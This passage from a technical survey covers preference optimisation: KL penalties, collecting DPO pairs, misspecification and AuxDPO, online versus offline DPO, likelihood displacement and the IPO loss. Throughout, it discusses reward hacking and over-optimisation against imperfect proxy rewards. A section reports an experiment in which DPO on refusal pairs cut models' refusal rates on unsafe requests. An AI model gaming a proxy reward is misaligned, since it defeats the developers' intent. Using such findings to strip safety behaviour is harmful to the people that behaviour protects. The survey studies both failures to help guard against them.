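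In insulin control, penalising changes in the situations that the policy reached helped, but penalising individual actions did not, since small changes in dosing accumulated into dangerous glucose levels. The two approaches are equivalent for a single answer to a prompt, but they differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, where it receives responses that it does not control.

### The case for and against a KL penalty

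A KL penalty helps when the proxy is accurate near the reference model and wrong further away. With Wahi's first proxy, a well-chosen β more than doubles the true reward, whereas removing the penalty reduces it to a third of its starting value. The language-model results in the table above also suggest this.

The penalty cannot correct a mistake about two answers that are equally familiar. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators trained with the same goal, points out that the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the optimal policy is

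$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y_1)}{\pi_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy alone determines which one the policy favours. Suppose the proxy scores the worse answer higher by 1. The policy is then 2.7 times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A larger β weakens this mistaken preference but never reverses it, and it weakens correct preferences in the same proportion.

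KL is also lenient towards rare answers, as the one-in-a-million example showed. Replacing it with χ² closes that gap, but at a price. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 1 gives a χ² of 999 whether the answer is an exploit or the correct solution to a hard problem. Where the purpose of training is to make rare good answers common, a penalty strict enough to guarantee safety may prevent most of the improvement. (Some DPO losses also build on χ², and they involve the same trade when it comes to setting the penalty's strength.)

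Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why training on imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has. The harmful policies they describe exist within any KL limit, but a training run may not reach them. Bounding the reward rules out the extreme case, because rare answers can then add little to the average. If the maximum reward is 1, an answer the policy gives 1% of the time adds at most 0.01. But clipping an unbounded reward is risky when rare outcomes really are worth a great deal, as in their example of a stock-trading agent, because it removes the incentive to account for them.

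Some safeguards against reward hacking also impede learning, so some researchers have looked for alternatives. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the policy's gradient during training. This steers the policy towards flat optima, where small changes to the model barely alter the proxy score. Under the paper's assumptions, overly sharp peaks in the score are associated with a reward model that fits the preference data poorly, so avoiding them keeps the policy where the proxy is more accurate. The penalty doesn't address errors that are smooth and consistent, such as scoring longer answers too highly, because they create no sharp peak to avoid.

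## Collecting preference pairs for DPO

DPO uses no scorer during training, so its training signal about quality comes entirely from the recorded preference pairs. Whoever collects the pairs therefore also chooses the proxy. The loss on each pair depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. A pair does not constrain the probability of any other answer, and a model may be unable to fit all the pairs at once.

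### Answers that nobody compared

A prompt might have three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, each with probability 1/3 under the reference model. The dataset holds two pairs, one from an annotator who preferred y₁ to y₂ and one from an annotator who preferred y₂ to y₁. The DPO loss is then lowest when the model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both meet this condition, although the second always gives the answer that nobody judged. Strictly, the second policy is only a limit, because its ratio of y₁ to y₂ is 0/0, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0).

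The problem can arise without disagreement. If the only pair ranks y₁ above y₂, two policies that give the answers y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of (0.99, 0.0099, 0.0001) and (0.01, 0.0001, 0.9899) have the same loss, because both make y₁ a hundred times as likely as y₂. Yet the first policy gives the preferred answer 99% of the time and the second gives it 1% of the time.

The general argument treats the values of log π − log π_ref for every prompt and answer as one long vector. Each preference pair is a row of a matrix, with +1 in the preferred answer's column, −1 in the rejected answer's column and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends on the vector only through its products with these rows, so it stays the same under any change whose product with every row is zero. These changes make up the matrix's null space. One of them adds the same constant to the log-probabilities of all the compared answers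 to a prompt. Probabilities must still sum to 1, so any probability the compared answers lose goes to other answers. The null space is vast because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, whereas the summarisation dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has 92,000 pairs.

Preference pairs therefore fix the probability ratio between two answers only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If a prompt has the pairs y₁–y₂ and y₃–y₄, the data don't fix the ratio between either of the first two answers and either of the last two. Adding a third pair, such as y₂–y₃, would connect all four. Many public datasets have one pair per prompt and so fix only one ratio per prompt.

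Where the probability goes depends on the starting point and the network, since the loss does not determine it. In a model that stores a separate score for each answer and turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, a gradient step on one pair raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount. The table shows the result after the two scores have each moved by 2.

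| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer rare at the start | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After training | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Preferred answer common at the start | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| After training | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |

In the upper case, most of the probability that the rejected answer loses goes to answers that nobody compared. This is a reason to be careful with preferred answers that the model would rarely write itself, such as those from a much stronger model.

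Real networks share parameters between answers, so a step on one pair also directly changes the scores of unseen answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a small recurrent network that makes three choices among three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three of the sequences, then applied DPO with a single pair that ranked one of those three above another. A substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them, while both sequences in the pair tended to become less likely. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. The trend was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and with two related losses, IPO and SLiC.

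The DPO runs were noisy, however. In one of them the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repeats at the same β gave different trajectories. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the many solutions that the loss allows. They also used a single pair to exaggerate the shortage of data, so the experiment shows that the drift can happen but not how large it is in a language model. Some drift is necessary if the best answer is missing from the dataset, because the model can reach it only by giving more probability to an answer that nobody compared.

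The pairs would not constrain a separate reward model's score for y₃ either. But reinforcement learning would then sample y₃ and score it, and an auditor could inspect the sample and its score. Offline DPO can raise the probability of y₃ without ever generating it.

### Models that cannot fit every pair

Even a dataset that compared every answer with every other would leave a second difficulty. As already noted, Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can lower true reward with unlimited, perfectly labelled data. Their proof begins with the loss on one pair of answers, i and j. Let p\*ᵢⱼ be the true probability that an annotator prefers i, and pᵢⱼ(θ) the probability implied by the model's implicit rewards, where θ stands for the model's parameters. With unlimited data, the average loss is the cross-entropy

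$$-p^*_{ij}\log p_{ij}(\theta)-(1-p^*_{ij})\log\big(1-p_{ij}(\theta)\big).$$

This equals the entropy of p\*ᵢⱼ, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence from pᵢⱼ(θ) to p\*ᵢⱼ. DPO therefore minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(\theta)\big),$$

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times the dataset compares i with j. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express. If the true reward belongs to that set, every term can be zero at once and the counts do not matter. If it lies outside, the model must accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the counts decide which. In statistics, a model whose available settings do not include the truth is called misspecified.

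Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the expected reward is 2. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. Raising the probability of a₁ relative to a₃ therefore always lowers the probability of a₂, the best answer.

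Suppose every pair in the dataset compares a₁ with a₃. The true reward difference is 1, so DPO sets βθ to 1. At β = 1 the policy becomes (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), and the expected reward falls to 1.85. The labels are right and the model fits them perfectly, yet it now rarely gives the best answer, a₂. The table shows the same example for other datasets, all with unlimited data and β = 1.

| Share of comparisons a₁–a₂ : a₂–a₃ : a₁–a₃ | βθ | Policy | Expected reward |
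|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 1.00 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 1.85 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 1.90 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 2.17 |
| 0 : 1 : 0 | −2.00 | (0.02, 0.87, 0.12) | 2.75 |

The boundary between success and failure follows from the slope of the weighted loss. At θ = 0 the slope with respect to βθ is

$$2(0.231)\,n_{12} + 0.381\,n_{23} - 0.231\,n_{13},$$

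where 0.231 is σ(1) − ½ and 0.381 is σ(2) − ½. The factor of 2 appears because the implicit difference between a₁ and a₂ is 2βθ. The loss is convex in βθ, so the model moves to a positive θ exactly when the slope is negative, which means when n₁₃ exceeds 2n₁₂ + 1.65n₂₃. Every positive θ gives an expected reward below 2. The condition doesn't involve β, which affects only the size of the damage. At β = 10, a dataset of only a₁–a₃ pairs lowers the expected reward to 1.97.

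Equal counts can still lower expected reward. If the reference model has θ = 2, and so gives a₁ 87% of the time, equal counts reduce θ to about 1.57 at β = 1. Expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87 because a₃ gains more probability than a₂. A collector would need to know the true rewards to work out safe proportions, and would then have no need to collect preferences.

The example also separates misspecification from poor coverage. Gopalan and colleagues recount a 2024 argument by Song and co-authors that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if every policy the model can express keeps each answer's probability at or below a fixed multiple of its reference probability. The example meets this condition with a multiple of 3, since each answer has a reference probability of 1/3. DPO still fails, so this kind of coverage is not sufficient, though it may be necessary.

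### What an explicit reward model or AuxDPO changes

A separate reward model does not have to share the policy's single parameter. If it can give the three answers any scores, and the comparisons connect all three, it will recover the true differences from unlimited data, regardless of how often each pair is compared. Reinforcement learning with those scores then chooses θ to maximise expected reward minus the penalty. At β = 1, the best θ is about −1, the policy is (0.09, 0.67, 0.24) and the expected reward is 2.42. The exact optimum cannot have a lower expected reward than the starting model, because keeping the starting model is always an option and incurs no penalty.

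This guarantee assumes an accurate reward model. A dataset of only a₁–a₃ pairs would teach the reward model nothing about a₂, so the first row of the table reflects a gap in the data as much as a fault in DPO. The 1 : 1 : 10 row is the fairer test, because its data include information about a₂. DPO gives that information too little weight. Real reward models are also finite networks and have fitting errors of their own.

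AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, keeps DPO's single stage and adds an adjustable offset δ for each answer in the data. The quantity inside the loss becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l).$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit every label without any change to the model. AuxDPO therefore requires δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) to average zero over the reference model's answers. Adding δ to the reward then would not change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy. The offsets fit the part of the true reward that the policy cannot act on, and θ fits the rest.

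In the three-answer example, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires a₁ and a₂ to have the same offset, δ. We set the offset of a₃ to zero. The true rewards of a₁ and a₂ exceed that of a₃ by 1 and 2, so βθ + δ = 1 and −βθ + δ = 2, which gives βθ = −0.5 and δ = 1.5. Every term of the weighted sum is now zero, so the counts don't affect the solution as long as the comparisons connect all three answers. With only a₁–a₃ pairs, the single equation βθ + δ = 1 allows any θ, and AuxDPO cannot help.

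At β = 1 this solution has an expected reward of 2.20, compared with 1.90 for DPO on the 1 : 1 : 10 data and 2.42 for the two-stage optimum. AuxDPO falls short of that optimum because its condition describes small movements away from the reference model. AuxDPO comes close to the optimum when β is large.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models of 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The model scored 39% after AuxDPO, 27% after DPO and 25% before either. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 52% after AuxDPO and 47% after DPO. They also measured how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. On this measure, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark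 and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

It is less certain that these gains come from curing misspecification. A dataset of n pairs has 2n offsets, and an 8-billion-parameter model usually has far more parameters than that. The gradients of the recorded answers are then likely to be linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the condition with a soft penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Offsets this loosely constrained might also help by fitting mislabelled pairs so that the model doesn't have to. In favour of the misspecification explanation, Gopalan and colleagues found clear gains when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where limited capacity should matter most.

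### Fixed pairs or fresh ones

Offline DPO uses pairs that exist before the run begins. In online DPO, the current model writes several answers, a judge (a person, a reward model or a verifier) ranks them, and training continues on the new pairs. Fresh sampling addresses the unseen-answer problem because, if probability shifts to an answer that appears in no existing pair, the model starts to write that answer and the judge can rank it low.

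In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying the number of training steps between updates to the model that writes the answers. For mathematics, a verifier compared final answers with known solutions, and each pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The open-ended test was AlpacaEval, which reports how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

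| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The offline pairs also came from this model, before training. The gap therefore measures how much performance drops when the model's own answers go out of date, separately from any effect of using another model's answers. Using fresh answers mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, but they didn't have to be fresh at every step. Refreshing them every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, within the error of the fully online run. The mathematics scores are based on checkable answers, but the larger AlpacaEval gap needs more caution because one AI model supplied the training signal and another judged the results,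 and the two may share biases that people do not have.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tests whether something other than the data could explain such gaps. Online DPO still did better than offline DPO with the same loss, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps, and a second pass over the offline pairs did not close the gap. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels, so the benefit cannot come only from learning more about what people want.

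Extra labels may help little if the answers stay the same. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), a study of protein-structure models, online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, online DPO averaged 0.71 on a 0-to-1 scale of structural similarity, whereas offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every label budget. The result covers one protein, and language models may differ, but it fits the view that a model eventually stops learning from a fixed pool of answers.

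Other comparisons favour fixed pairs. *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, found that offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied more. The paper's explanation is that online training amplifies the reward model's biases by optimising against its live scores, whereas offline DPO uses the scores only once, to label a fixed set. This is plausible, since repeated queries to an imperfect scorer are what make over-optimisation possible in reinforcement learning, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. The value of collecting fresh answers depends on how well the judge ranks them.

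The source of fixed answers also matters. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, which has no instruction tuning, did better when trained on answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both already tuned to follow instructions, did better with their own answers. A weak model may have few good answers of its own, so it gains more from a stronger model's. A tuned model has less to gain from those answers, which can still be improbable under its own distribution (the upper case in the softmax table).

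Studies disagree about which tasks benefit most from fresh answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) varied only the source of the data and found that the model's own answers helped mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found the reverse, with a gap of 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval. The comparisons differ, since Lanchantin and colleagues compared old and new answers from one model, and differences in judges may also contribute to the disagreement. The type of task alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to collect fresh answers.

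Mixing fixed pairs with fresh ones sampled from the model is a reasonable compromise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of the model's own answers before training and adding them to an existing dataset, which avoids running a judge inside the training loop. A run can also use the two kinds in sequence, but fresh pairs rarely come first. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) suggests this is because the run would then end on fixed data, which brings back the mismatch that fresh sampling was meant to remove.

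### Which answers to put side by side

When the labelling budget is limited, developers must choose which comparisons to buy. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that training converges faster on pairs with a wide reward gap, provided that the current model already gives the better answer much more probability than the worse one. It also finds a trade-off between faster convergence and staying close to the reference model.

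In the three-answer example, the reward gap is widest between a₂ and a₃. Training DPO on only those pairs gives the highest expected reward in the earlier table, 2.75, but it also moves the policy 0.66 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.27 for the two-stage optimum. At β = 1, reward minus penalty is 2.09 for DPO on those pairs and 2.15 for the two-stage optimum, so DPO has moved the policy further than is optimal under the shared goal.

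Fast convergence is a limited aim, because pairs that the model already ranks correctly do little to expose its mistakes. Filtering pairs by reward gap also changes the counts nᵢⱼ, so it alters the objective as well as the speed of convergence, and a limited model settles on a different policy.

When a reward model scores several answers and the collector pairs the highest with the lowest, the top answer is disproportionately likely to be one that the reward model overrates. Lanchantin and colleagues chose this scheme because it is simple and stable. On verifiable tasks, they instead paired a correct and an incorrect answer at random, and skipped prompts where the answers were all right or all wrong. Random pairing avoids selecting extreme scores, but skipping those prompts means there is no training signal on problems that the model never solves.

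### Mistaken and uncertain labels

Preference labels are noisy because annotators make mistakes and many pairs are close in quality. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite concerns that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy. In their mislabelling model, each label flips with probability ε, however clear the choice was. In their uncertainty model, labels follow Bradley–Terry with the true reward difference divided by ω, so a larger ω moves every choice probability closer to 50%.

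With unlimited data and a model that can express any policy, uncertainty has the same effect as a stronger penalty. The learned reward is r/ω, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/(ωβ)). Setting ω to 2 is therefore equivalent to doubling β.

Randomly flipping preference labels with probability ε changes a true preference probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At ε = 0.25, a true reward difference of 2 looks like 0.80, a difference of 1 looks like 0.47, and no difference can look greater than log 3, or about 1.1. The flips preserve the order of the answers for any ε below one half. They also leave the failure condition in the three-answer example unchanged, because they multiply all three terms of the slope by 1 − 2ε. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal without reversing it, unlike a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers.

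With finite data, random flips can mislead. Im and Li derive a bound for a simplified setting in which every response is a single token and the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters on a sphere. One response is right for the first cluster and the other response for the second. After a limited amount of training, and if the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

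$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)\quad\text{when}\quad \varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

Here N is the number of pairs, d is the dimension of the representation, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and c is a constant. The bound holds with high probability. As N grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half, because √(log N/N) falls from 0.21 at 100 pairs to 0.03 at 10,000. Looser clusters require many more pairs for the same tolerance. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 raises (2 + γ)/γ from 3 to 21, which multiplies the number of pairs needed by roughly fifty, or slightly more because of the logarithm.

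Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B show the same broad pattern. Accuracy falls as the flip rate rises, and how fast it falls depends on how the data are distributed. Both the bound and the experiments concern how well the model ranks pairs, which only weakly predicts the quality of the answers it writes. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries.

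## Choosing the DPO loss

A developer can train on the same preference pairs with several different losses. Write Δ for the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between a pair's answers:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

The standard DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(βΔ). It depends only on Δ, so training can lower it while both answers become less likely. It also keeps falling as Δ grows, so the loss itself does not limit Δ. Alternative losses address one or both of these problems.

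### What a gradient step does

The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the first term in the inner brackets raises the preferred answer's probability and the second lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability, under the model's implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would be preferred. It is 0.5 at the start of training, close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected answer, and close to 0 when they strongly favour the preferred one. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this factor can make the model degenerate.

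Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.2 each, and other answers share the remaining 0.6. One training run ends with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and another with 0.04 and 0.01. The preferred answer is four times as likely as the rejected one in both cases, so at β = 1 both runs have a loss of −log 0.8, or 0.22, and a gradient weight of 0.2. But the first model gives other answers 50% of the time, and the second gives them 95% of the time.

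Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. It is the null-space argument from the previous section, applied to one pair. They also note that the weight approaches zero once Δ is large, however improbable the two answers have become. Nothing in the loss then restores the preferred answer's probability.

### Why both probabilities can fall

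In a real network, answers share parameters, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can also lower the preferred answer's. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a small step on one pair could not lower the preferred answer's probability, because its log-probability would change in proportion to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is never negative.

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step in the direction g_w − g_l changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l, and the rejected answer's in proportion to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖². Both fall when

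$$\|g_w\|^2 < g_w\cdot g_l < \|g_l\|^2.$$

For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by −1 and −3. The loss falls because the gap grows by 2, even though both answers become less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this kind of coupling "gradient entanglement".

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named likelihood displacement and traced it to similar internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. When each answer is a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those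 two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the score of a quite different token the most.

As a toy case, let each token's vector be a single number that measures how affirmative it is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding by a multiple of −1 − (−2) = +1, which is the affirmative direction. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, a move of 1 changes them to 0.28, 0.03 and 0.69. "No" is now eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but the model usually answers "Yes". (The example keeps the token vectors fixed. Training also adjusts them, which works in favour of the preferred token.)

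Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked it to agree or disagree in one token, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. For OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. For Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

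For longer answers, they derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to fall, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as free parameters and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so it needed an experimental test. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from different points in the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback and trained three models on each group separately. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more for groups with higher scores, and it rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, which *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues,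 2024) had linked to displacement, did not predict the effect.

CHES also depends partly on response length. Hidden embeddings within one model tend to have positive inner products, so pairs with a longer rejected answer tend to score higher. Filtering by the raw score would therefore also change the mix of lengths in the data, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalised version.

### The refusal experiment

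Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. A small reward model broke ties. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals.

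DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so that does not explain the drop. When both answers in a pair are refusals, lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

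Both the data and the loss contributed to the fall in refusal rates. A pair of refusals shows which one the reward model scored higher, but not whether to refuse. The same is true of a pair of harmful answers, and training on either kind alone also lowered refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered them again. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's likelihood also prevented the fall. Refusal rates rose less than with filtering, but filtering discarded at least 85% of the labelled data.

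Later work mostly confirms that displacement is common but offers competing explanations. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes probability concentrating on answers the model was already confident in, while both recorded answers become less likely and already improbable answers are disproportionately suppressed. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that handle both images and text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs that are similar by the model's own measures. Guo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that fluent answers start with far higher probabilities than random text, so imprecise updates are more likely to lower those probabilities than raise them.

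### Whether a falling likelihood is a bad sign

Some fall is unavoidable in the usual DPO pipeline. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred answers, and the result becomes the reference model. The preferred answers then look roughly like samples from π_ref, and their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

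The right-hand side is zero when training starts and negative as soon as the model changes. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) makes this argument. In the first section's three-answer example, for instance, the optimal policy at β = 1 raises the average true reward from 0.7 to 1.35 but lowers the average log-probability of answers drawn from the reference model by 0.33.

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues checked whether a fall in the preferred answers' likelihood on held-out prompts went with worse answers. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, first rose as the likelihood fell, then declined once it had fallen past a certain point. The researchers conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement under the standard pipeline.

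This reply explains why the probability falls on average, but not where it goes. In the refusal experiment, both answers in each pair were samples from the reference model, so the average log-ratio over fresh samples had to fall there too, but that does not explain a shift from refusing to complying. The reply is also weaker when training skips the initial fine-tuning. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* found little trend in the implicit rewards without that stage, but Razin and colleagues still found sharp falls without it in their single-prompt experiments.

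*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why answers can improve as their likelihood falls. A large drop in an answer's likelihood can come from a few tokens rather than from a general change in how the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5, but in a typical answer the token with the largest drop fell by about 10. That drop would make the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely even if every other token's probability stayed the same.

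Raising the likelihood of the preferred answers is not a reliable goal either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and compared their answers with those of other models on 433 prompts. Neither a higher likelihood for the preferred answers nor a wider gap between the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers consistently improved a model's estimated chance of beating the others. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps were associated with worse results after about 1,000 training steps. Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower likelihood tended to produce more varied output and do better on new prompts. The study used a reward model to compare the answers,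 so it doesn't show whether people would have agreed.

A likelihood curve alone therefore can't distinguish useful shifts in probability from harmful displacement. Someone has to sample the answers that gained probability and judge them.

### Margins without a limit, and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a separate problem with the DPO loss, which appears when one answer wins every recorded comparison with another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite reward difference, so the optimum of the shared goal gives the losing answer a probability of zero for any finite β. Although β is meant to limit movement, here it affects only how quickly the loss flattens. The gradient weight falls to 1% at Δ = 46 when β is 0.1 and at Δ = 4.6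 when β is 1, but it never reaches zero.

Unanimous records are common because most pairs are judged only a few times. If annotators prefer one answer 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three, and a single comparison is always unanimous. In the two-stage procedure, a reward model that does not fit the data perfectly will usually give a finite reward difference. DPO removes that separate model, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the argument that this also removes an important source of regularisation. In practice, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps keep Δ finite.

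Identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative, starts from a different goal. It maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from some fixed policy μ, minus the usual penalty β KL(π‖π_ref). Its optimal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'|x)\big]\right).$$

A win probability lies between 0 and 1, so Δ for any two answers cannot exceed 1/β at this optimum. Suppose μ gives two answers equally often and the first always beats the second. Against a random draw from μ, the first wins with probability 0.75, counting a comparison with itself as a half, and the second wins with probability 0.25. The optimal Δ is therefore 0.5/β. The IPO loss makes that value the target:

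$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

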